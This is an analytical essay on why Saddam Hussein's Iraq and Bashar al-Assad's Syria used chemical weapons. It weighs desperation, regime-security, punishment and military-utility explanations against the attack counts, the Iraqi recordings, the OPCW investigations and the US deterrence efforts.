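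It is also unclear how desperate Saddam would have had to be. Brill describes another recording in which he tells his commanders that even the loss of Basra "wouldn't be the end of the world". He may have been trying to keep their spirits up. If he meant it, the trigger he set in March 1987 was a situation less dire than a fight for survival.

Iraq's restraint was only partial. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on Sardasht, an Iranian border town, although Basra had not fallen. Asadzade puts the toll at 130 dead and 8,000 injured, and counts 30 chemical attacks on civilian centres in the last phase of the war. Sardasht was not the large city Muhammad had in mind, and Iraq never gassed Tehran, but Iraq had started attacking civilians with gas before the emergency Saddam had described.

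### The offensives of 1988

Iraq used chemical weapons most heavily near the end of the war. The Wilson Center's *Part I* reports that Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that it had used 1,800 tons of mustard, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin from 1983 to 1988, in roughly 100,000 munitions (19,500 bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets). Woods and colleagues add that Iraq used about two-thirds of its chemical weapons in the final 18 months. If Iraq's declarations are accurate, its average monthly use in those months was five or six times that of the preceding four years.

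Those 18 months began in early 1987, when Basra was still under threat, so the figure covers more than 1988. But Iraq kept using gas at that pace after the danger receded. Its commanders had used gas mainly to break up Iranian attacks. In the spring of 1988 they began using it in their own attacks, starting with the recapture of al-Faw in April. The table compares the course of the fighting with the use of gas. Its spending figures come from Zanders.

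| Year | Military position | Military spending as a share of output | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Iraq holds Iranian territory | 12% | Scattered, according to Iran |
| 1982 | Iran drives Iraq out and crosses the border | 18% | Tear gas, then reports of lethal agents |
| 1983 | Iran attacks repeatedly | 24% | Almost daily by November |
| 1984 | Iran attacks repeatedly | 29% | Mustard, and the first use of tabun |
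| 1986 | Iran captures al-Faw | 24% | More extensive than in 1984 |
| 1987 | Iran fails to take Basra | 24% | Steep increase, including attacks on towns |
| 1988 | Iraq recovers its lost territory | 23% | Heaviest, and now in support of Iraqi offensives |

Up to 1986 the survival explanation does reasonably well. After that it would predict less gas as Saddam became safer, and the opposite happened.

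The explanation is plausible for April, when nobody could know how quickly the Iranian army would give way. Saddam may have felt unsafe and wanted to finish the war with every weapon he had before his luck changed. Iran had not given up its aim of removing him, Iraq was deep in debt, and he had been surprised before. At a meeting after the recapture of al-Faw, he still warned that the situation was dangerous and that any spark could start a world war. The explanation is much less plausible for July, after three months of victories.

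Military utility is a simpler explanation for Iraq's use of gas in 1988. By then Iraq had larger stocks and years of practice, and its opponents were running short of men. The gas also seems to have worked. Asadzade cites the letter in which Ayatollah Khomeini explained why Iran accepted the ceasefire. Khomeini mentions the enemy's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's inability to neutralise them. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander of Iran's forces, feared that Iraq might do to the city of Tabriz what it had done to Halabja. Iraq had been firing long-range missiles at Iranian cities since February, and Saddam had sent word through Arab governments that he would use weapons Iran had never considered. Exhaustion, economic trouble and the growing American naval presence in the Gulf also influenced Iran's decision, so it is hard to say how much the gas contributed.

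According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam believed that chemical weapons had halted Iran's offensives and saved his regime several times. The Special Advisor to the DCI similarly writes that gas helped Iraq turn back human-wave attacks "when all other methods failed". On the recordings from 1984 to 1987, however, Iraqi leaders discuss gas alongside other methods that were still available to them. The phrase suggesting a last resort comes from a summary written long afterwards.

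### Halabja and the Anfal campaign

The attacks on Iraq's Kurds are even harder to explain as a response to a threat to the regime's survival. Kurdish fighters had been helping Iran in the north, and the government responded with the Anfal campaign of 1987 and 1988, destroying villages, deporting their inhabitants and gassing people who stayed. Prosecutors later charged the campaign's leaders with genocide.

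Halabja, a Kurdish town near the Iranian border, had military importance. Iran opened an offensive there on 13 March 1988, and by the night of the 15th Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had nearly captured the town, according to The Trench. On the 16th Iraqi forces began attacking it with mustard and sarin. Most of the victims were civilians. Asadzade puts the deaths at about 5,000 and MERIP at 4,000 or more, while Zanders cites a 1991 book whose author accepted only 100 to 200 as confirmed. The higher figures are the usual ones, since the low one counts only confirmed deaths in a town that outsiders could barely reach. The book's author also entertained the claim that Iran was responsible.

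It is uncertain whether Saddam ordered this attack. *Saddam Hussein's gassing of the Kurds* (Alvira, 2022) describes conflicting accounts. An FBI interrogator reported that Saddam accepted responsibility for the decision, while a CIA officer who questioned him reported a flat denial. Former officers said the order came from the top. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, said it did not, and that Saddam reacted by withdrawing his generals' permission to use gas. Nobody has found a written order. One transcript suggests that Saddam had doubts about the timing of operations in the north because an Iranian offensive in the south worried him more.

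*Saddam Hussein's role in the gassing of Halabja*, by Palkki and Lawrence Rubin, concludes that Saddam created conditions in which his commanders thought it permissible, even desirable, to gas Kurds indiscriminately. He punished nobody for Halabja and later decorated the men who ran Anfal. Brill found a recording in which Saddam mentions giving his cousin al-Majid full authority in the north so that al-Majid would not have to keep consulting Baghdad. This is hard to reconcile with Saddam's claim in March 1987 that only he could order the use of gas. He may have relaxed the rule for attacks on the Kurds, or he may have approved attacks in general terms and left the rest to al-Majid. If al-Majid chose the targets, Saddam's fear of losing power can explain why he gave permission, but not why each attack took place.

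In a recording of one of his meetings, al-Majid recalls telling pro-government Kurdish leaders that they had to abandon their villages because he was going to attack with chemical weapons and would not be able to warn them on the day. He was using gas to empty the countryside, which fits Koblentz's theory of regime security much better than it fits gambling for resurrection.

But even regime security implies that the regime is in some danger, and the attacks continued after the danger from Iran had passed. Iran accepted the ceasefire resolution on 18 July. On 9 August, the Iraqi leadership discussed its triumph and the damage to Iran in a meeting recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam and Ba'th Party Members Discussing the Iraqi Victory* (1988). The fighting stopped on 20 August, and Zanders notes that chemical attacks on the Kurds continued well after that date. The Kurdish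 rebels had lost their main ally and had no prospect of marching on Baghdad. Saddam was using the army freed by the end of the war with Iran to finish his war against them, when he had little to fear from anyone.

### How many people Iraq gassed

Estimates of the number of Iranian victims vary widely, partly because mustard gas can cause illness years later. The Wilson Center estimates that 100,000 Iranians were exposed, nearly 30,000 of whom were still receiving treatment more than three decades later. MERIP cites Iranian health officials who in 2000 put the number exposed at about 60,000. It also cites an Iranian diplomat who claimed, off the record, that 60,000 had died and more than 440,000 others had been exposed to some degree. No other source used here gives figures close to his, and Iran's government has an interest in high ones. The number of people exposed is also a poor indicator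 of the number killed.

### What Iraq said in its defence

Iraq's main excuse was that Iran had used chemical weapons first. Aziz made this claim in 1988, when he first acknowledged Iraqi chemical warfare to the press. In April 1990 Saddam told visiting American senators that Iraq had thought of producing the weapons only after Iran used them in the battle for Khorramshahr, and that it had kept quiet at the time to avoid panic in the army.

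Claiming that Iran had used gas first was legally useful to Iraq, because its reservation to the Geneva Protocol allowed it to retaliate with gas. But Iraq's own files contradict the claim. Its military intelligence recorded only four Iranian uses of gas before April 1987, all of them tear gas. The earliest was in 1983, after the Khorramshahr battle and more than a decade after Iraq's chemical weapons programme began. Al-Khazraji, who had less reason to protect the regime after he defected, believed that Iraq used chemical weapons first.

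Iraqi officials also declined when the UN team offered to investigate their allegations against Iran in March 1986. The following spring they let inspectors in and showed them shells that they said were Iranian and soldiers with mustard injuries. The specialists found no mustard in the shells and could not determine who had caused the injuries. Iraqi prisoners in Iran had already described being hit by their own side's gas by mistake. Whether Iran used chemical weapons later in the war is a separate dispute, and any such use would not excuse attacks that Iraq had made years earlier.

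Iraq's leaders spoke of defending the homeland, but they put more effort into falsely claiming retaliation than into arguing openly that Iraq faced destruction and had no choice. They apparently expected other governments to accept reprisal more readily than necessity. The denials after August 1988 were cruder. Aziz declared that Iraq respected the Protocol, and in September the government refused to admit a UN team that wanted to investigate the attacks on the Kurds.

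### The response abroad and what Baghdad made of it

The UN Security Council took years to name Iraq as the user of chemical weapons. On 29 March 1984 Nizar Hamdoon, Iraq's representative in Washington, told the State Department that Iraq wanted a statement by the Council's president instead of a resolution, which carries more legal weight. He asked that the statement mention earlier resolutions and progress toward ending the war, and that it not say who had used the gas. The Council issued its statement the next day, and an American official noted that it contained everything Hamdoon had wanted. American diplomats also had instructions to seek a vote of "no decision" on Iran's draft condemnation.

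In 1985 the UN Security Council said it was appalled that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian soldiers, but it did not say who had used them. Nor did its first resolution condemning their use, in February 1986. A presidential statement that March finally identified Iraqi forces, but no resolution did so for the rest of the war. On 26 August 1988, while Iraq was still attacking the Kurds, the Council passed Resolution 620, which condemned chemical warfare without mentioning Iraq. Zanders quotes the British ambassador's explanation that the Council "didn't want to upset the applecart", meaning the new ceasefire.

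Washington said little about Iraq's chemical attacks, though it knew a great deal about them, because it did not want Iran to win. Donald Rumsfeld, President Reagan's envoy, met Saddam in December 1983, a few weeks after Shultz had learned of the almost daily attacks. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, finds no reference to chemical weapons in the detailed notes of their conversation. Between 1983 and 1990 the United States guaranteed $5 billion in credit for Iraqi purchases of American farm products. It also gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian positions, including images and maps. Rick Francona, an American intelligence officer at the Baghdad embassy, later said that this help included planning for the recapture of al-Faw. When he toured the battlefield, he found nerve-agent antidote and signs of decontamination. He recalled that Washington suspended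 its cooperation, but only for some weeks.

Other governments put trade first. In the 1980s Britain's trade minister, Paul Channon, rejected a colleague's plea to stop the sale of a chlorine plant to Iraq, saying a ban would hurt other exports. After the war both houses of the US Congress voted for sanctions over the gassing of the Kurds, but they failed to agree on a common text, and the Reagan administration opposed sanctions. Meanwhile, some American officials suggested that Iran had killed most of the victims at Halabja, a claim based largely on intelligence that outsiders could not check.

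The recordings show that Iraqi leaders noticed the weak international response. In 1985 Saddam predicted that foreigners would tolerate harsh measures against the Kurds in wartime because they would see the rebellion as an attempt to weaken Iraq. At the meeting in March 1987, Muhammad complained that the UN had produced nothing but denunciations in seven years of war, and al-Duri remarked that "no one asks us why you struck". When al-Majid described his plans for the Kurdish villages, he asked, "Who is going to say anything? The international community?" and answered with an obscenity.

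In *A Poisonous Affair* (2008), Joost Hiltermann argues that Baghdad took the lack of clear condemnation as tacit approval to escalate. Zanders goes further and thinks the silence must have convinced Iraq that its attacks were legitimate. The recordings support the narrower claim that al-Majid had concluded nobody would stop him. He did not claim that anyone approved of him, and a government that believed its attacks were legitimate would have had less need to deny them.

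The Wilson Center stresses that Washington had little influence over Saddam and that he deeply distrusted it. When he learned in November 1986 that the United States had been secretly selling arms to Iran, he took this as proof of a conspiracy. On a recording in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he blames America and England for the loss of al-Faw. He would not have relied on American protection, but he could still see that his chemical attacks had few consequences for him. He did take consequences into account when they seemed real. According to Brill, Iraqi intelligence officers planning chemical strikes in the north in 1987 considered how close the targets were to Turkey.

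In the simple model, Saddam's expected penalty was close to zero from 1984 onwards, so even a slight gain was reason enough to use gas, whether or not he was desperate. The danger he was in probably influenced how much gas he used in 1986 and which cities he spared in 1987. But his record cannot show how much punishment a desperate ruler will accept, because nobody seriously threatened to punish him, whereas the United States explicitly warned Assad.

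## Counts of attacks in Syria and what they say about motive

Nobody has published recordings of Assad's private meetings like those of Saddam's, so researchers have mostly had to infer Assad's motives from the number, timing and targets of the attacks.

### The GPPi count

The largest public count of chemical attacks in Syria is in *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin. Schneider and Lütkefend reviewed 498 reports of attacks between December 2012 and April 2018. They accepted 336 and rejected the rest, which were implausible, lacked supporting evidence or had already failed an international investigation.

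"Nowhere to Hide" sorts the 336 attacks it counts into three grades of confidence. A "credibly substantiated" attack needed one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. A "confirmed" attack needed two highly reliable sources or three secondary ones, and a "comprehensively confirmed" attack needed three highly reliable sources or the verdict of an international body. Each grade holds roughly a third of the attacks, so the evidence for more than a hundred of them is fairly weak.

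Schneider and Lütkefend attribute about 98% of the attacks to the regime and the rest to Islamic State. They also find that about 90% took place after the Ghouta attack of August 2013, but their count covers only eight months before Ghouta and more than four and a half years after it. The rate rose from roughly four attacks a month to five or six. Even that small increase may partly reflect better reporting, because at first doctors in rebel areas had little experience of chemical injuries and reporting was haphazard. The count is better evidence that Assad's forces kept using gas after Syria joined the CWC than that they used it much more often.

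Schneider and Lütkefend (2020), in *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*, later raised the count to 349 attacks out of 519 reports. The last took place on 19 May 2019, when government forces fired chlorine rockets at rebel positions near Kbanah, a village in the north-west.

Most of the evidence came from medics, rescue workers and activists in rebel-held areas, who had an interest in publicising the regime's crimes. The grading system reduces that problem. A bigger problem for judging motive is that these people worked mainly in towns. An attack that injured three fighters in a trench was less likely to be recorded by a clinic or on camera than one that injured thirty people in a market town, so the count probably misses more attacks on the front line than attacks on civilians.

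### Why official lists are shorter

International investigators have confirmed far fewer attacks, mainly because of how they have to work. An OPCW fact-finding mission first determines whether anyone used a chemical weapon. A separate Investigation and Identification Team then tries to identify who used it, but only if the mission found that use was at least likely and an earlier joint OPCW-UN team issued no report on the case. The joint team lost its mandate in November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal, and the identification team began work only in June 2019.

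By January 2026 the new team had investigated seven incidents. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) adds that the organisation was still preparing a fact-finding report on another 16.

The seventh case shows why progress is slow. It concerned a single chlorine cylinder that fell near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, a town in northern Hama province, on 1 October 2016. According to OPCW (2026), the team worked on the case from March 2024 to December 2025, reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and simulated over 40,000 ways the cylinder could have fallen. The team could not compel anyone to cooperate, and Assad's government had never let it into the country.

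The team also chooses cases partly for their severity and the quality of the available evidence. Its findings are therefore more reliable than GPPi's on who carried out a particular attack, but less useful for showing when and where the regime normally used gas. An attack's absence from the official list is not evidence that it didn't happen.

### The peaks and the battlefield

Schneider and Lütkefend find that chemical attacks rose during the major battles of the war. The table sets four peaks beside the fighting.

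| Peak | The fighting | Recorded chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hama, spring 2014 | Rebels try to cut the highway between Damascus and Aleppo | At least 43 in three months |
| Idlib, March to June 2015 | Rebels drive the government out of almost the whole province | 58 |
| Aleppo, 2016 | The government besieges and retakes the east of the city | 55 in the Aleppo region over the whole war |
| Eastern Ghouta, early 2018 | The government overruns the last large rebel enclave near the capital | 19 |

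The government was losing ground during the first two peaks in attacks and gaining it during the last two. Desperation could explain the attacks in Hama and Idlib, but it cannot easily explain those in Eastern Ghouta, where the rebels were surrounded. As in Iraq in 1988, the attacks continued after the danger to the ruler had receded.

Helicopters dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita, in Hama province, and its surroundings at least 17 times in 2014. One resident told investigators that the regime gassed the town every time the rebels advanced toward Hama city. That timing would fit an army in trouble, but the resident called the attacks retaliation, and the helicopters hit the town instead of the advancing fighters.

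The peaks also followed the movements of one unit, the Tiger Forces. This elite formation under Suheil al-Hassan had helped pioneer the systematic use of barrel bombs, improvised bombs that crews push out of helicopters. In late 2017 the unit moved to northern Hama, and on 4 February 2018 a helicopter dropped chlorine on nearby Saraqib. On 13 February the army announced that the Tigers were moving to the Damascus countryside, and within days barrel bombs, some containing chlorine, began falling on Eastern Ghouta.

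Some of the variation in chemical attacks may therefore reflect where one commander was fighting rather than how frightened Assad was. The two are hard to separate because the regime sent its best troops to the battles that mattered most.

### Idlib in 2015

The Idlib campaign is the most useful case for judging motive because government forces were losing. In late March 2015 a new rebel coalition called the Army of Conquest captured Idlib, the provincial capital, after four days of fighting. It then attacked along the highway between Aleppo and Latakia, and the government's lines collapsed repeatedly. If Assad's forces used gas to avoid defeat, the attacks should have mainly hit the advancing rebels.

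Schneider and Lütkefend attribute 58 chlorine attacks in this campaign to the government. Only three of them hit areas that the two sides were fighting over. Most of the others hit rebel-held towns and villages, sometimes far behind the front.

A few of these places had military importance. Qaminas and Binnish, for example, were staging grounds for the assault on Idlib city. But helicopters also attacked the remote hill villages of Jabal Zawiya at least 11 times. They hit one village, Kansafra, four times in six weeks, although the government had no chance of retaking it.

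Rebels took the city of Jisr al-Shughur in late April, but up to 150 government fighters held out in a hospital complex outside it for another month. Helicopters dropped chlorine three times on the village of Mashmshan, five settlements from the front line, and four times on al-Bashiria, six settlements from it, instead of concentrating on the rebels besieging the hospital.

Schneider and Lütkefend calculate that the average target was 1.25 settlements from the front in March and 3.8 in June. The average would rise if commanders kept attacking the same towns while the front moved west, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they were choosing more distant targets. The maps of the front also came from volunteers on Wikimedia Commons, and mapped front lines are unreliable during a rout, but an error of one or two villages would not change the overall pattern.

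One reason so little gas fell on the front is that helicopter crews, flying high to avoid anti-aircraft missiles, could not aim accurately and might have gassed their own troops. Schneider and Lütkefend themselves consider these weapons almost useless for supporting soldiers in close combat. The scarcity of attacks on the front therefore does not prove that Assad was indifferent to the fate of his army there.

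The fact that the regime kept attacking distant villages at all is better evidence of its motive. It had few working helicopters, and it used some of them on raids that could not stop the retreat. The chlorine attacks also started before the rout, which does not fit a gamble to reverse a defeat. The joint team of the OPCW and the UN blamed the government for two attacks on 16 March, at Sarmin and Qaminas, when the government still held Idlib city.

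### Punishment as a strategy for survival

Schneider and Lütkefend explain the pattern as collective punishment. The regime was short of soldiers and money, so it could neither garrison hostile areas nor win over the people in them. It tried to make life there unbearable so that civilians would flee or turn against the rebels, and government territory would seem safe by comparison. Writers on counterinsurgency sometimes call this "draining the sea".

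Gas was a late addition to this strategy. Government aircraft began bombing rebel cities in March 2012 and dropping barrel bombs that August. The first chemical attack in the GPPi data came on 23 December. The chlorine bombs developed out of the barrel bombs, and the same units dropped both from the same helicopters. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that Assad's government saw gas as one more way of hurting people in what it regarded as a war for its survival, while Washington treated gas as a separate category of weapon.

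On this view, the threat to Assad's survival matters a great deal because it led him to adopt a strategy of mass violence in 2012, but it doesn't explain the timing of individual gas attacks years later. He would have used gas when losing, to stop rebels from building a rival government, and when winning, to make the remaining rebel-held towns surrender. This is closer to Koblentz's theory of regime security than to gambling for resurrection.

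An explanation that covers both advances and retreats is hard to test by the timing of attacks. The choice of targets is a better test, but the results are mixed around Damascus, where 123 of the 336 attacks took place. The regime mostly fired chlorine from the ground there, and Schneider and Lütkefend report that its fighters prioritized rebel trenches and tunnels. A rebel commander told them that these fighters avoided targeting open positions close to their own lines because they feared the wind would blow the gas back.

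Ground-launched weapons made up about nine-tenths of the attacks in this region. If that share holds for all 123 attacks there, they account for about a third of the attacks in the whole country. Some of them hit civilians, as the sarin rockets of August 2013 did. Still, the claim that the regime consistently preferred civilian targets fits the helicopter campaign in the north-west much better than the siege warfare around Damascus. There, the regime seems to have used chlorine as an ordinary battlefield weapon against entrenched fighters, which supports O'Brien and Stein's military explanation.

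It is also unclear how much the use of gas added to the punishment. Schneider and Lütkefend cite a survey of refugees in Turkey that found people who had lost their homes to barrel bombs were less likely to support the opposition. In another survey, up to 71% of refugees from neighbourhoods that had suffered violence and loss would accept a compromise with the regime, compared with 35% of those from untouched areas.

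Both surveys cover violence in general, of which gas was a tiny part. The number of Syrians who had fled to neighbouring countries rose from 65,000 in April 2012 to more than 500,000 eight months later, around the time of the first recorded chemical attack. Ordinary weapons were therefore enough to empty towns. The regime may have expected gas to frighten people who had learned to live with shelling, but the surveys cannot confirm that it did.

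### Burke's test of desperation

*Should the U.S. Carry Out Punitive Strikes in Reaction to Chemical Weapons* (Burke 2019) concludes instead that the regime used gas mainly when rebels were taking territory, and calls the attacks "an act of desperation". Patrick Burke, a journalist who had previously researched political violence, compared monthly counts of chemical attacks from 2017 to 2019 with events recorded by ACLED, a project that catalogues armed conflict.

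Burke also tested rival explanations: the number of battles, government seizures of territory, low-level violence such as suicide bombings, riots, protests, and developments such as ceasefires. None had a statistically significant correlation with chemical attacks, which he took as support for his own explanation.

The series covers only about 30 months, too few to support a firm conclusion. With 30 observations, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between battles and gas attacks were 0.3, a test of this size would miss it nearly two times in three. Failing to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly when the same test includes several explanations. Rebel advances, government advances and battles also tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

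Many of the months probably contained no chemical attacks, since GPPi recorded none between April 2018 and January 2019. The result may therefore depend on a few months with many attacks. Burke's article does not give the size of the effect or the margin of error. His list of about 105 attacks since 2013 is less than a third as long as GPPi's. If the missing attacks were mostly small ones on quiet fronts, leaving them out could make the link with rebel gains look stronger than it was.

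The period Burke's data cover fits poorly with the theory that the regime used chemical weapons out of desperation. By 2017 Assad had recovered Aleppo, and the Russian air force was protecting him. The data start too late to include Hama in 2014 and Idlib in 2015, when the regime was in far more danger. In 2017 the regime might have lost some villages or an airbase to a rebel advance, but Assad would probably have stayed in office. Burke reasonably notes that losing the civil war would probably have ended the regime, but the regime could lose territory in a given month without losing the war.

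Even a strong correlation would not establish the motive, since a gas attack after a rebel advance might reflect desperation, military opportunity or a wish to punish the nearest rebel town. The resident of Kafr Zeita who linked the gas to rebel advances was describing punishment. Monthly national totals cannot distinguish between these motives, or even show whether the attacks came before or after the rebel gains and in the same province. A better test would break down GPPi's longer series by week and province and record what each attack hit.

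Burke and GPPi both think the regime used gas to weaken the rebels' hold on the population, and connect this with the regime's survival. They disagree about whether sudden losses of ground triggered the attacks or the attacks were routine. The peaks in attacks in 2014 and 2015 are consistent with both explanations, but the evidence from Eastern Ghouta favours routine use.

### Ghouta, Khan Shaykhun and Douma

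The three most notorious attacks took place in very different military situations. At Ghouta in August 2013, Assad's forces fired rockets carrying sarin into suburbs that rebels still held despite the regime's gains elsewhere that summer. GPPi puts the death toll at more than 1,000.

Ghouta fits the survival explanation better than either of the later attacks. The enemy was close to the centre of power, the attack was large, and Assad carried it out despite an explicit American warning. But it was hardly a last resort, because by GPPi's figures about 30 smaller attacks preceded it. It is also uncertain whether anyone intended so many deaths. And if the aim was to clear the suburbs, the attack failed, since the regime did not retake them until 2018.

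By the time of the attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, Assad was much safer, as his forces had retaken eastern Aleppo four months earlier. But a rebel offensive in northern Hama was putting them under pressure locally, and the US government assessed that the regime had used sarin because it feared losing critical territory. This is believable, because losing Hama's airbase would have grounded many of the helicopters on which the regime relied. OPCW investigators who examined the previous autumn's fighting described the base as the backbone of air force operations in the area.

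Khan Shaykhun was also one of several attacks. *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* (2020) summarises the investigators' findings that a government aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the nearby village of Ltamenah on 24 March, a helicopter dropped chlorine on the village's hospital the next day, and another sarin bomb followed on 30 March. Including Khan Shaykhun, sarin was used three times in twelve days during one rebel offensive.

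The United States made this assessment just after firing missiles at a Syrian airbase. The assessment concerns the loss of important ground, not the fall of the regime, so it supports a weaker version of the desperation theory, in which commanders take bigger risks when a local front is in danger. But Khan Shaykhun was behind rebel lines, so the motive here too could have been partly to punish a town that supported the rebels.

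By 7 April 2018, the Syrian regime was winning the war and the battle for Douma. Its forces had broken up the rebel enclave of Eastern Ghouta, and Douma was the last town holding out. Food and water were short, and families were living in basements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports the OPCW's finding that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings that day, killing 43 people whom investigators identified. The town surrendered the next day.

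During the offensive on Eastern Ghouta, rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles but only 19 chlorine attacks. Yet nearly all the survivors Schneider and Lütkefend interviewed remembered fearing gas, and many had feared it since the sarin attack of 2013. Between bombardments, residents demonstrated for a settlement. A member of a local negotiating committee said the last chemical attack increased the pressure to surrender, because people feared another one and did not expect anyone abroad to prevent it.

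Of the three attacks, Douma is the hardest to explain by a threat to Assad's survival. Douma would probably have fallen soon anyway, and defeated rebels may prefer blaming gas to admitting that they had already lost. But gas could still have saved the regime days of street fighting and many soldiers' lives, which is a military reason to use it that a secure ruler also has.

### The turn to chlorine

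Before Ghouta, Assad had a large stockpile of nerve agents. From the spring of 2014 his forces relied mainly on chlorine, which accounts for at least 89% of attacks in the GPPi data. Chlorine is far less lethal than sarin. Medical workers and rescuers recorded 188 deaths and more than 5,000 injuries from chlorine, so the average attack killed fewer than one person.

Supply partly explains the use of chlorine. Syria gave up its declared stockpile in 2014, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country. A government that could no longer use sarin freely would have turned to something else, and chlorine was cheap and Syrian industry already handled it.

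But supply is only part of the explanation, because the regime still had some sarin. It used sarin in 2017, and OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions that May. How much usable sarin Assad had kept is still unknown, but if he had plenty, he was holding most of it back.

Schneider and Lütkefend suggest that chlorine's low lethality made attacks less likely to make international headlines. In the simple model, using chlorine reduced the expected penalty C, and may have kept most of the benefit for a campaign of intimidation. Chlorine was more attractive still because the CWC allows it for civilian use. Assad's government denied all the attacks and publicly condemned the use of chemical weapons by anyone.

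The ban, then, probably still influenced the regime's behaviour. It had removed most of the sarin and made another massacre on the scale of Ghouta risky, and Assad's forces adapted to what outsiders would punish. But they kept poisoning people, and there is no sign that anyone in Damascus found doing so unthinkable.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of the norm from that of the fear of air strikes. A ruler who cared only about American missiles would also have chosen the less conspicuous poison. But Assad faced the threat of missiles largely because other governments regarded gas as worse than barrel bombs, which killed far more Syrians and never led to a comparable threat. The norm may have affected Assad mainly by leading other governments to threaten him.

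### Who gave the orders

Until recently, most of the evidence about the chain of command came from defectors, intercepted messages and aircraft movements. Assad's fall in December 2024 opened the country and its archives to investigators. The most informative result so far is the OPCW's report on Kafr Zeita, the first case in which a Syrian government cooperated with the Investigation and Identification Team.

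OPCW investigators concluded that a helicopter from Hama airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, dropped the chlorine during an operation to halt a rebel advance on Hama city. It injured 35 people they could name and affected dozens more. According to information they obtained, the military's General Command, acting under the president's authority, had by then given operational commanders the power to use chlorine. The head of Air Force Intelligence passed the commanders' requests to the units that arranged for the weapons to be delivered and loaded.

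If this is right, chlorine had become routine enough by October 2016 for commanders in the field to use it without asking Assad each time. As with al-Majid in northern Iraq, the ruler's fear of losing power may then explain why he allowed such attacks but not why a particular one took place. The commanders used chlorine because they wanted to save Hama.

Delegation also fits poorly with the idea of gas as a last resort, because rulers usually keep control of a step that might bring in a foreign army. Saddam insisted in 1987 that only he could order gas attacks, at least against Iran. Assad may have considered chlorine attacks low-risk enough to delegate while keeping the decision on sarin for himself, but the Kafr Zeita findings concern only chlorine and do not establish who approved the sarin attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun.

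The evidence for the delegation has gaps. The published report does not reproduce an order, and it withholds the names of the officers and the president. The flight records that the new government handed over in September 2025 show no helicopter leaving Hama at the relevant time. Experts told the investigators that the regime might well have left a chemical mission out of its records for secrecy. That is plausible, but missing entries cannot confirm the attack. The investigators also received recordings, supposedly of the pilot's radio conversations, but could not authenticate them.

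The timing of two meetings is also suggestive. The army's chief of staff visited a command post 28 kilometres from Kafr Zeita on the day of the attack and met the head of Air Force Intelligence there. He held a similar meeting at the same place on 25 March 2017, the day a helicopter dropped chlorine on the hospital in Ltamenah. But senior officers had ordinary reasons to visit a threatened front, and nobody has published a record of what they discussed.

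Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. Inspectors found thousands more pages at undeclared sites in May, when analysis of the earlier boxes was still under way.

*Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, quotes Nidal Sheikhani, the director of a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks. Sheikhani said in October that the documents identify those who issued orders to use the weapons. The article does not quote any such order, and the new government has a strong reason to publicize the old one's guilt. Until the OPCW publishes its analysis, Sheikhani's statement is only an indication of what the documents may contain.

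SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, considers the main obstacle to prosecution to be the lack of evidence linking the programme to the approval of specific attacks. Syrian authorities arrested 18 suspects in 2026, including several former major generals. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A signed order would provide much of that evidence, but it might not explain why the officer signed it. Researchers would need minutes or letters in which Assad and his generals discussed their reasons to learn whether they feared defeat, wanted to punish a town or expected to get away with it.

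## Attempts to deter and disarm Assad

Assad, unlike Saddam in the 1980s, faced serious threats over his use of gas. He received American warnings before his first recorded chemical attack, came close to an American bombing campaign in 2013, and suffered missile strikes in 2017 and 2018. Between the 2013 threat and the 2017 strikes, he joined the CWC and gave up most of his arsenal. His dealings with the United States are the best evidence of how foreign pressure can affect a ruler who fears losing power.

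In Syria, deterrence failed repeatedly, but compellence, the use of threats to make someone do something such as surrender weapons, largely worked. Most theorists would have predicted the opposite. They usually expect compellence to be harder because, as Jeffrey Knopf told Abukins in an interview about his book with Moran and Bowen, everyone can see the leader giving in. A leader who merely refrains can say he never meant to act.

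### The red line

According to Hanna Notte, who interviewed American and Russian officials about Syria's disarmament, the Obama administration first warned Damascus privately in July 2012, and Obama raised the subject at a veterans' conference on 23 July. That day a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman, Jihad Makdissi, read a statement about his country's chemical weapons stocks. The Arms Control Association notes that many people took it as Syria's first confirmation that it had such weapons.

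Obama gave his famous warning on 20 August, when a reporter asked whether he might send the military to keep the weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, he replied that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that crossing it would change his calculus and bring "enormous consequences".

Obama's threat was vague, because he did not say how much gas would amount to "a whole bunch" or how he would respond. He was at least as worried about theft of the weapons as about their use, and he was warning other armed groups in Syria as well as the regime. A Syrian general could reasonably have concluded that the warning did not cover a small attack.

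In the same answer, Obama said that Assad had lost legitimacy and needed to step down. This also weakened the threat, because a threat needs assurance, a believable promise that compliance will not be punished. Knopf uses an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which "take one more step or I'll shoot" implies that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. Brown University's summary of *The Art of Coercion*, a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, makes the same point about coercion in general. If Assad thought the Americans would try to remove him whatever he did, he had little to gain by obeying them about gas.

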